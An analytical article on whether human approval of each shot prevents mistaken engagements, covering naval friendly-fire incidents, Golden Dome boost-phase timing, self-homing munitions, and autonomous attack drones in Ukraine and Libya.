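Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports these details from the Navy's investigation.

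The crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, like those fired at the ships earlier in the attack. They had labelled the two jets "unknown" and thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening and had worked badly for weeks.

The ship's IFF system also failed repeatedly during the deployment, sometimes displaying old replies or failing to attach a reply to the right track. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know it was failing. A missing friendly reply therefore seemed to them to be evidence about the aircraft rather than a fault in their own equipment.

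Other sensors were less useful than usual. The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the engagements, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Both launches happened within about one minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the first jet.

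Investigators mostly blamed the commanding officer, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They found his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, and also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025.

The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), stresses too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates who challenge a mistake. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. But The War Zone reports that officials also said the IFF fault affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident on correcting faults in Aegis.

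Public accounts of the heavily redacted investigation do not give the Aegis setting. They consistently describe the shots as the captain's decision, which suggests that a person approved them.

### Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes a US Central Command statement blaming "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers would take to mean ground-based missiles.

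Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays a different explanation from the Wall Street Journal's sources, who said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot misidentified the jets and fired three missiles, one at each. They also said that Kuwaiti forces had declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar, so the pilot may have relied on that classification. Central Command declined to comment further. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still described the losses only as Kuwaiti friendly fire. The case is poor evidence about automation, because no inquiry has been published and, if the Journal's sources are right, a person fired each missile.

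### Would approval of each shot have helped?

Four of these cases have official findings on the causes. The table separates equipment faults, human mistakes, and failures to pass information between people and equipment.

| Case | Equipment and its settings | People | Between people and equipment | Who ordered the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Aegis tracked the airliner correctly | Misreported its altitude and identity | Displays made a climb hard to see | The captain |
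| Tornado, 2003 | Criteria too broad; the aircraft's IFF had failed | Fired early, as trained | Second IFF code not loaded; limited air picture | The crew; firing mode not stated |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track, in Hawley's account | Misjudged the track | "Ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode, in Hawley's account | Disputed |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and Link 16 faults | Misjudged the jets; slow to cease fire | Crew unaware that IFF was failing | The captain |

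Requiring approval for each shot did not prevent the Vincennes or Gettysburg accidents, because both captains approved the shot. A strict automatic rule might have been safer in the Vincennes case. The airliner was climbing, at an altitude of roughly 12,000 feet (3,700 metres) and a speed of about 195 metres per second. A rule that allowed fire only at objects below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second would have excluded it on both altitude and speed. But a captain worried about F-14s would probably have needed a looser rule, and the operator's wrong identification could have satisfied part of it.

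The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide whether to fire, but almost all their information came from the same computer. Approval might have helped if they had used the time to wait for another radar update or call the neighbouring battery. Whether approval could have helped in the F/A-18 case depends on which account is correct. If the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, a separate order to fire would have given somebody a chance to notice that the track was false. If the command centre deliberately ordered the launches, a person had already approved them, and this did not prevent the mistake.

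A second source of information that did not share the first one's fault would have been a better safeguard in these cases. The Gettysburg's captain would have interpreted a missing reply differently if warned that the ship's IFF was unreliable.

These cases show that every kind of error in the table can occur even when a person makes the decision. They cannot be used to estimate how often human approval prevents a mistaken shot, because navies and armies open inquiries when a missile hits the wrong aircraft, while an officer who looks at a doubtful track and decides not to fire usually leaves no public record.

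### Golden Dome and the boost phase

The planned US missile defence, Golden Dome, would raise this problem in space too. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a shield for the United States, including space-based interceptors that can hit a missile in its boost phase, while its motors are burning. He put the cost at $175 billion that May. A missile in its boost phase is a bright, relatively slow target that has not yet released its warheads or decoys. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, but its boost phase lasts only three to five minutes.

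Suppose that a solid-fuel missile burns for 180 seconds, that sensors need 45 seconds to detect and track it, and that an interceptor averages 4 km per second. The farthest missile it can reach before burnout is then at a distance of

reach = 4 km/s × (180 − 45 − decision time in seconds).

Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a few are near any one launch site at any moment. The number of interceptors the country needs is therefore roughly proportional to the inverse square of each interceptor's reach. These figures are illustrative and ignore the interceptor's own acceleration.

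| Time for a decision | Reach before burnout | Interceptors needed, compared with an instant decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 540 km | 1 |
| 10 s | 500 km | 1.2 times as many |
| 30 s | 420 km | 1.7 times as many |
| 60 s | 300 km | 3.2 times as many |

Giving an officer 30 seconds to decide would require about 65% more interceptors than automatic fire, and a minute would more than triple the number. If the missile burned out after 130 seconds, a 30-second decision would require 2.4 times as many. A ship's captain can gain time by moving the radar to an aircraft, but earlier warning would gain little for Golden Dome, because the available time runs from the missile's launch. The need for extra interceptors gives Golden Dome's designers a strong financial reason to shorten or remove the human decision.

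Officials have said less about approval than about cost and technology. Trump's order contains no rule on who must approve an interception, and the Pentagon has not published engagement rules for the system. The Pentagon gave NOTUS a general assurance about a human in the loop. For boost-phase defence, that could mean a person with ten seconds to press a button, or an officer who switched on an automatic mode hours earlier. The second is closer to what the April 2026 targeting doctrine discusses.

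In those first seconds, the officer or the computer would also have to distinguish an attack from a satellite launch. The two can look alike soon after lift-off, and space programmes carried out more than 200 orbital launches in 2024. Advance notice of launches, the location of launch sites and the number of rockets would help. Twenty missiles rising from known silos within a minute, for example, are very unlikely to be carrying satellites. A single rocket from a mobile launcher would be harder to identify, and a mistake could destroy another nuclear power's spacecraft over that country's territory.

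Later layers of the defence leave more time. Crews of ground-based interceptors, which hit a warhead during its long flight through space, have minutes to consult commanders. The case for automatic fire is therefore much weaker there, even if the same Golden Dome software controls both layers.

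## Weapons that find their own target after launch

A soldier aims a Javelin anti-tank missile at one tank before firing it, but may launch a Harpy without knowing whether there is a radar in the area it will search. In both cases, the launch is the last human decision. US policy accepts this for many weapons if crews try to keep other targets out of the seeker's view. That is fairly easy when a missile searches for a few seconds, but very hard when a weapon searches hundreds of square kilometres.

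The table lists eight types of weapon in rough order of how much the person launching them knows about what they will hit.

| Weapon | Recognition cue | Search area | Search time | If it finds no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin (anti-tank missile) | Heat image the gunner locked on to | None | None | Misses if it loses the lock |
| AIM-120 (air-to-air missile) | Radar echo near the predicted position | Width of its radar beam, a few kilometres | Seconds | Flies on until it runs out of speed |
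| Naval Strike Missile | Infrared image matching a ship type | About 280 km² in the example below | Minutes | Search ends with its fuel |
| LRASM (anti-ship missile) | Ship's radar signals, then its infrared image | Larger, as it flies farther | Minutes | Search ends with its fuel |
| Brimstone (anti-armour missile) | Radar echo of an armoured vehicle | Area the crew sets before launch | Seconds | Destroys itself |
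| SMArt 155 and BONUS (artillery shells) | Heat, plus a radar or laser profile | Up to 3.2 hectares for each BONUS submunition | Seconds | Submunition destroys itself |
| CAPTOR (torpedo mine) | Sound of a submarine | Fixed zone around its anchor | Weeks or months | Batteries run down |
| Harpy (loitering munition) | Radar signal in its library | Area chosen before launch | Up to nine hours | Destroys itself |

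### Lock-on before and after launch

Before firing a Javelin, the gunner places the target's heat image in the sight and waits for the missile's seeker to lock on. The gunner can therefore check that the seeker has locked on to a tank and not a burning lorry beside it, though this does not help if the tank is friendly. In flight, the seeker compares each new image with earlier ones and steers towards the best match. Ukraine has used the Javelin very successfully against Russian tanks, according to *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*.

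The AIM-120 usually locks on after launch. The pilot picks an aircraft on the fighter's radar, and the missile flies towards a predicted meeting point, with corrections from the fighter on the way. The missile switches on its own radar for the last part of the flight. Engineers call the region where this radar can find a target its acquisition basket. If the beam is 10 degrees wide and the target is 15 km ahead, the basket is 2.6 km across. An aircraft at the centre that turns across the beam at 250 metres per second can leave the basket in about 5 seconds, and a different aircraft may be inside it.

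Lipton (2023), a New York Times reporter, writes that homing missiles generally cannot be recalled and quotes Paul Scharre comparing them to a police dog sent after a suspect. In Hawley's account, the Patriot interceptor that destroyed the F/A-18 near Karbala in 2003 also found the wrong object with its own seeker.

Thousands of air-to-air missiles home by themselves this way. *All The Weapons A Single Navy Fighter Squadron Launched* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that one US Navy squadron fired hundreds of air-to-air and air-to-surface weapons during the 2026 war with Iran. Many air-to-surface weapons fly to fixed coordinates, so the total does not show how many of the weapons had to find their own targets.

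### Recognising a ship or an armoured vehicle

Over longer distances, the target can move so far that the missile has to search for it and recognise it. The Norwegian Naval Strike Missile can fly at least 185 km, which takes about ten minutes at 300 metres per second. In that time, a ship sailing at 30 knots could move 9.5 km in any direction, which leaves an area of about 280 km² to search. The missile searches with an infrared camera, which emits nothing that could warn the ship, and compares the image with stored ship types. This method works better on ships than on vehicles, because ships are large and usually stand out against the water.

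The American LRASM, or Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, also detects ships' radar signals and uses them to narrow its search before its infrared camera takes over. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, claims that it can find a specific ship within a group. *B-2 Spirit Stealth Bomber Employs AGM-158C LRASM in SINKEX* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the US Air Force revealed in June 2026, after an exercise to sink a ship, that the B-2 bomber can carry the missile. Navies normally hold these exercises with a decommissioned ship in cleared waters, so a hit does not show whether the missile would avoid hitting a neutral ship nearby.

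Brimstone is a British missile designed to attack columns of armoured vehicles, and the crew can fire it without seeing them. Its radar has a wavelength of about 3 mm, short enough to reveal features that distinguish a tank from a car. The crew can restrict the search to a set area, for example to protect friendly troops in front of that area, and the missile destroys itself if it finds no matching target there.

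British rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to pick out each target, so the Royal Air Force commissioned a version of Brimstone that can also follow a laser held on the target. In September 2011, its Tornado jets fired about two dozen Brimstones in radar mode at a column of armoured vehicles in the Libyan desert. The missile could search for targets on its own in both wars, but there were far fewer harmless vehicles around the Libyan column. Britain has supplied Brimstones to Ukraine since 2022, but reports of individual strikes there seldom make clear whether the crew or the missile selected the vehicle.

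### Sensor-fuzed shells and torpedo mines

The German SMArt 155 and the French and Swedish BONUS are artillery shells that each open above the target area and release two submunitions. These spin as they fall so that their sensors sweep the ground in a spiral. If the signals match an armoured vehicle, the submunition fires a metal slug at it. The submunition cannot steer towards a vehicle outside its spiral.

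A BONUS submunition can search 3.2 hectares, equal to a circle with a radius of about 100 metres. A tank at 20 km/h could drive from the centre to the edge in 18 seconds, and a shell may take a minute to arrive. The shells are therefore best against vehicles that an observer has just seen parked or moving slowly, and in that case the gunner knows fairly well what is inside the circle. Ukrainian gunners have reportedly fired both types at Russian armour. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts such shells from its ban if they meet several conditions, including that each submunition attacks a single target and has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.

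The CBU-105, an American bomb, does the same on a larger scale with 40 small warheads. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, reports in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that US forces used it in Iraq in 2003 "with devastating effect". He gives its best coverage as 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 7 hectares. He also says a higher release spreads the warheads over 15 acres, but that is only 6 hectares, so one of the figures must be wrong.

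CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule anchored in deep water. Once active, it ignored surface ships and released the torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. Nobody could know at launch which submarine would pass, or when. Work nevertheless considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. He classes CAPTOR as an autonomous weapon, although the US directive excludes mines.

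### Harpy

Harpy matches radar signals rather than images, so it can find a radar hidden under a camouflage net, but only while the radar is transmitting.

CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that writers often cite Harpy as an example of a fully autonomous weapon. Tan thinks Harpy arguably met the Pentagon's definition in the early 1990s, long before that definition existed. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* lists Harpy under anti-radiation systems, along with Israel's Harop and Taiwan's Chien Hsiang.

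### Why US policy accepts approval at launch

The US Department of Defense counts homing missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that the only targets the seeker can acquire when it switches on are ones an operator selected. The policy thus relies on these tactics to make the missile likely to hit what the crew chose at launch.

For example, a crew firing the Harpoon, an older American anti-ship missile, may know an enemy ship's range and bearing. It can then have the missile's radar switch on late, close to the ship's expected position, so that it searches only a small patch of sea. If the crew knows only the bearing, the radar has to switch on earlier and search along the whole line, where it may find another ship first. The missile therefore fits the clause much better when the crew knows both range and bearing.

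The clause sets no minimum probability, so even the highest one a crew can achieve may be low. It also mentions only other "targets" in the basket, not ferries or fishing boats. To protect those vessels, a commander has to rely on the law of war and the directive's general aim of preventing unintended engagements.

Supporters of approval at launch point out that older weapons gave people no more control after release and were far less accurate. Half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet (1 km) from their targets, according to Work, while guided weapons typically miss by tens of feet or less. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) similarly warn in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that arguments about future weapons sometimes start from an idealised version of human control and ignore how existing weapons use autonomy.

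That is a fair reply to anyone who wants a person to control every weapon until impact. But accuracy helps only if the seeker has found the right object. If it has mistaken a ferry for a warship, the missile will hit the ferry. Work himself accepts that a weapon which selects its own target is more likely to hit friendly forces or civilians than one whose target a person has selected.

### How area and time weaken the decision to launch

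*Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), a report by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, describes a problem with using loitering munitions over land. The person launching one may not know when or where it will strike, and there are many civilians and civilian objects on the ground. For that reason, many of these munitions reportedly require an operator to approve the strike.

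A simple formula shows how the problem grows. Call an object a lookalike if it is harmless but would pass the weapon's recognition test. If there are d lookalikes per square kilometre, the search area is A, and r more enter it each hour of a search lasting T hours, the weapon could come across up to

n = dA + rT

lookalikes on average. Suppose there is one for every 10 km², and ignore new arrivals. A BONUS submunition then has about one chance in 300 of having a lookalike in its search area.

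The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) would have done much worse. The United States developed this small flying weapon after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers in an area of 62 square miles (160 km²). At the same density, that area would contain 16 lookalikes. If it also contained one real launcher and the weapon was equally likely to meet any of the 17 objects first, it would attack the launcher only 6% of the time.

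Better recognition would help a great deal. If lookalikes were scattered at random, with an average of one per 1,000 km², the chance that the area contains at least one would fall to 15%. But the officer launching the weapon would need to know that density. Recognition software that makes few mistakes in a desert may make many more near a town.

LOCAAS passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it. According to Work, they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the search area or duration increased. A data link would have let an operator check the target, but it would also have cost more and given an enemy something to attack.

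CAPTOR shows that a long search is not necessarily dangerous. Deep water contains almost no lookalikes, so d and r are close to zero, and even months of waiting add little risk of hitting a civilian object. The formula does not cover the danger that the weapon recognises the object correctly but attacks it in the wrong place. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* points out that the radar a missile homes in on might be on top of a school or a hospital. In nine hours, a mobile radar could also drive from an empty hillside to a hospital car park, and a Harpy could not detect the difference.

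The 2012 version of the US directive required designers to limit how long a weapon could take to complete its attack. The 2023 version added a limit on the geographic area (Scharre, 2023). A weapon that cannot finish within those limits has to stop or obtain new instructions. Both limits reduce n, but the directive gives no figure for either.

### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The US Navy's experience with an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile shows how quickly the search area can grow. The missile entered service in 1982 with a range of several hundred miles, far beyond that of the launching ship's sensors. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a blog post based largely on the work of naval historian Norman Friedman, explains that the Navy combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and direction-finders to estimate where ships were. Reports were usually less than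 an hour old when they reached the launching ship.

If a ship can sail at speed v and its last known position is t hours old, it can be anywhere within an area of

A = π(vt)².

The missile needed about half an hour to fly 250 nautical miles (463 km). By then, a ship sailing at 30 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 2,400 km², even if its position at launch was known exactly. If the position report was already an hour old at launch, the ship had three times as long to move. The area grows with the square of the time, so it was nine times as large, at about 21,800 km², slightly larger than Wales.

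Planners used the ship's estimated course and speed to predict its position, and they chose routes that tried to keep merchant ships out of the missile's view. Near the expected position, the missile flew a winding path. It searched for enemy radar signals and used its own radar to lock on, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. Those signals could help distinguish a warship from a merchant ship, but only if the warship was transmitting. The search used fuel, which reduced the effective range from 450 to about 250 nautical miles.

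In one simulation from the 1980s, 17 of 139 missiles hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutral ships. About one hit in ten was on a neutral ship. The Navy's goal was for 90% of missiles to hit the intended ship. These figures are only a rough guide, because Naval Gazing does not name the source of the simulation and the result would depend on how much neutral traffic the simulation included. The 53 hits on other enemy ships were errors only if the commander had approved an attack on one particular ship rather than on the enemy fleet.

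According to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*, the Navy withdrew the missile in 1994 without ever having used it in combat. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes its short life to the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships at such distances, and to how far a fast ship could move during the missile's flight. These doubts clearly made the missile less useful, but they were probably only part of the reason for withdrawing it. The Soviet fleet it was meant to attack had also ceased to be the main threat, and the Navy wanted more missiles for land targets.

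The same calculation applies on land. Tan imagines a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 20 km/h, each could be anywhere within 6.7 km of where the aircraft saw it, an area of 140 km², nearly as large as the one LOCAAS was meant to search. Tan finds it unclear whether the original approval lets the swarm hunt for single tanks. Because the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, the swarm probably should not do so without an operator's approval, which it cannot get if the radio link is down.

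## Drones that finish the attack without a radio link

Small attack drones in Ukraine often lose their radio link in the last few hundred metres of flight, when the pilot most needs to steer, so both armies have installed software that can complete the attack without the pilot. In most cases with public evidence, a person picks the target before the link fails. Ukrainians have also described drones that pick their own targets, but only in tests, and those accounts come from people who promote the technology.

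### How jamming moved recognition on board

The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. A jammer drowns out the radio signals that carry the commands and the video. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She describes portable Russian jammers that protect a valuable vehicle or position out to 200 or 300 metres, and larger ones that disrupt much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, and hills or buildings can cut the link without any jamming. Even a working link may lag by two to three seconds, in which time a lorry driving at 36 km/h moves 20 to 30 metres.

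Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a vehicle with a jammer that reaches 250 metres. The pilot loses control 12.5 seconds before impact. If the drone's software has locked on to the vehicle by then, jamming does not stop the attack, because the camera and computer are on board. According to CSIS, such software could recognise targets from an average of 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres in earlier versions.

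Some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the drone can fly only as far as the cable allows.

### Four levels of autonomy

"AI drone" can mean any of the last three levels in this table, and sometimes only a drone that navigates without GPS.

| Level | What the person does | What the drone does | Who selects the target |
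|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted to impact | Finds the target and steers into it | Follows commands | The pilot |
| Marked target | Finds the target and marks it on the screen | Tracks the marked object and steers into it | The pilot |
| Proposed target | Confirms or rejects what the software highlights | Detects and labels objects, then attacks the confirmed one | The pilot, from the software's suggestions |
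| Area search | Chooses an area and types of target before launch | Searches, recognises and attacks | The drone selects the individual object |

Once the pilot has marked a target in flight, the software follows it from one camera frame to the next. A Javelin missile's seeker works in much the same way, but its gunner locks on before launch. In principle, the software can follow the object without identifying it. The pilot has approved that particular attack but cannot call it off if the link then fails. If smoke hides the vehicle and the tracker jumps to another one nearby, the pilot may never find out.

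A drone that proposes targets also needs recognition software, which is prone to errors in unfamiliar conditions. The pilot can reject a false alarm but may overlook a target that the software missed. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* says this recognition helps operators spot objects and lock on to them.

In an area search, the last human decision is approval at launch, as with a Harpy. But the Harpy looks for radar signals, and few civilian objects emit similar ones, while a camera-guided drone has to distinguish a military lorry from a civilian one by appearance. Under the US definitions, a drone that searches an area and attacks what it recognises is autonomous. Of the other three levels, the piloted drone is ordinary remote control and the other two are semi-autonomous.

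A drone can use the same camera, computer and recogniser to propose a target or to search an area. The main difference is whether the software waits for a person's confirmation. Gerald Mako warns in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that armies write rules for a weapon when they buy it, but a software update a week later may greatly expand what it can do.

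### Hit rates and numbers

Ukrainian drone operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. CSIS puts the overall rate at 10 to 20% without onboard guidance and 70 to 80% with it. With that guidance, a unit might need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

Interviewees from several units and companies agreed on these rates, but some of those companies sell the guidance. Nobody has published a trial in which the same pilots attacked the same targets with and without the guidance. A "hit" means only that the drone struck within a reasonable distance of the aiming point, so a tank that is hit may survive. For a skilled pilot who already succeeds 40% of the time, a rise to 75% would nearly double the rate.

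Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. If the total stayed the same and half the drones hit 75% of the time instead of 15%, hits would roughly triple, so the figures do not support the outlet's claim of "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power".

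No public count shows whether Ukraine reached that share. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that deliveries of all drones rose almost 3.7-fold from the same period of 2025. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports that the defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, claim a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes this year. In their trials, each drone had to fly 2 km, detect and lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. The trials test recognition as well as tracking, but they do not show whether pilots in combat confirm the target before the drone attacks.

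### Russian drones

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, reported in June 2025 that Russian developers had announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with a homing system. The developers say that an operator chooses the target and the drone then strikes by itself, which makes it a marked-target drone. ISW also cites a Russian industry source who claims that new software lets one operator fly several FPV drones, switching control between them while the others cruise.

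In December 2026, UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reported what Rob Lee, an analyst at the American Foreign Policy Research Institute, had told the BBC. Lee said that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones, its version of the Iranian Shahed, against Kyiv. He added that their automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors. It is unclear from his remarks whether a person confirmed each target.

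Captured drones could provide better evidence. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry opened TrophyLab, a platform where vetted companies, researchers, military units and foreign partners can see technical findings on captured Russian weapons and ask to examine the hardware (Tech.eu, *Make robots fight instead of people*, 2026). This helps Ukrainian engineers, but if the findings stay among vetted users, outsiders cannot check an accusation about a particular strike.

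### What Ukrainian officials said in 2026

Mykhailo Fedorov is a leading Ukrainian advocate of drones that choose their own targets. In July 2025, as minister for digital affairs, he told RBC-Ukraine that fully autonomous drones might still be years away. He became defence minister in January 2026, and by June he was describing cheap drones that "will search for targets and destroy them" as the next step, according to dev.ua.

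*Enter the killer robots*, Kramer's May 2026 report in the New York Times, found that the use of AI in Ukrainian weapons was still in its infancy. AI mostly helped pilots find targets, such as a camouflaged tank in a forest. Fedorov's aides said the technology focused mainly on equipment, not soldiers. But one Ukrainian system that CSIS describes detects infantry, civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, so the people who set its target list decide which of these it may attack.

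In July, after President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him as minister, Fedorov said that a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot had been tested in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea, but not mass-produced. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) gives no date, target or result for the strikes. Fedorov's access to such information as minister gives his claim some weight, but he was also considering a job with a company working on new military technology, including this weapon.

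On 26 September Fedorov launched the "Army of Robots", a private initiative to fund and develop mainly ground and humanoid robots. The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches 'Army of Robots' initiative* reports that it aims to have a humanoid robot kill an enemy soldier for the first time within six months and to carry out a successful assault without infantry within a year. Its website calls for "full autonomy", according to NDTV, but the narrator of its launch video says that people control the robots from a safe distance. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots*, notes that the video is AI-generated and shows work too complicated for Ukraine's present robots. The initiative is evidence of Fedorov's plans rather than the army's current capabilities.

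An attack without infantry does not require autonomy. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, and people steered the robots remotely.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a drone attacked people without human selection comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's final report to the Security Council in March 2021. It concerns fighting in which Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove back Khalifa Haftar's forces. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the main passage, in which the panel wrote that armed unmanned aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", as well as other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops.

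The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The word "find" suggests that the weapons could search an area for targets, but a drone that follows a marked target also needs no connection once it has locked on. The passage describes what the weapons could do and does not establish how their crews used them on any particular day.

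The word "or" leaves unclear which attacks involved ordinary piloted aircraft. The panel reported that the two kinds of weapon together caused significant casualties among Haftar's forces. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that the autonomous systems killed anyone.

A person can also fly the Kargu-2 manually, as KPBS (2021) notes. Its Turkish maker, STM, denied that it could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Its denial is weak evidence too, because STM had promoted the drone's machine learning and had a clear interest in avoiding the accusation. The panel's report gives good reason to suspect that such a weapon was used in Libya, but it does not document any attack in which the drone chose the target.

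### The "Terminator mode" test

New Scientist published a more specific claim on 10 June 2026 in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that a military unit had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. According to Glavnoe.in.ua, they flew three to five kilometres to a chosen section of the front and attacked whatever they found there. They had no radio link and sent back no video. Piloted drones later inspected the area, and Kokhanovskyy gave the result as "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

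If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, people chose the area and the drones selected the soldiers. But he was not there, and he has a commercial interest, since he is developing autonomous interceptors and wants Ukraine to relax its rules. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. A later inspection could find bodies and a wrecked truck, but it may not show what hit them, because artillery and piloted drones are also used heavily on that front.

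Accounts of those rules differ. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, that would outlaw the marked-target drones that Ukraine buys openly. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, which is more plausible. It also reports that officials were discussing looser rules with defence companies.

Together, the claims by Kokhanovskyy and Fedorov make it likely that Ukraine has tried area-search drones in combat, but they do not show that it uses them routinely. In November 2026, WGCU's NPR report *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* still described the drones in Ukraine as remotely controlled by people.

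### Why wreckage and video rarely settle who selected the target

Investigators who find a camera, a computer and recognition software in a wreck can establish that the drone could have recognised a target, but not that it chose one, because the same equipment can track an object that a pilot marked. This problem applies to the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The explosion may also destroy the drone's memory, and Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to stop Russia copying it.

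Video is ambiguous for a similar reason. A box around a vehicle may mean that the pilot marked it or that the software proposed it. If the picture cuts out before impact, a pilot may have flown the drone into a jammer's range, or the drone may have been completing the attack on its own. Mako points out that an area-search drone with no link leaves no video or operator's log. A drone on a fibre-optic cable emits no control signal even though a pilot steers it throughout, so radio silence does not prove autonomy either.

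The people who know what happened often have reasons to exaggerate or deny it. Fedorov announced a carrier drone that delivers two small attack drones, which, according to Babel, then "autonomously find and attack targets". An operator of the carrier drone told UNITED24 Media that he sets the route, chooses the targets and watches it work. Both descriptions could be accurate if "find" means the drone locates a target the operator has already chosen.

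To establish reliably whether a person approved an attack, investigators would need the order given to the crew, the drone's settings at launch and an intact record of what the software detected and when a person confirmed it. The army that launched the drone normally holds the order and the settings, and the impact may destroy the record. Outsiders can therefore verify what a drone is capable of more easily than whether a person approved its attack.

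### Interceptors that hunt other drones

Ukraine also uses small interceptor drones to ram or blow up Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. In June 2026 Fedorov announced that a new system had automated 95% of the process, from launch to the destruction of the target, and had passed its first combat tests in the Kharkiv region. According to Ukrainian News, an operator still follows the targets, selects one and gives the command to engage. The interceptor then flies to the Shahed, recognises it and attacks. A person therefore approves each shot, although headlines have described the interception as autonomous.

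Automating the flight saves far more labour than removing human approval would. If 100 Shaheds are within reach for 20 minutes and a pilot needs 10 minutes to fly each interception, the defenders need 50 pilots. If the drones fly themselves and an operator spends 30 seconds choosing each target and giving the command, three operators are enough. Automatic approval would make those three operators unnecessary, but it would also remove the last check on the target.

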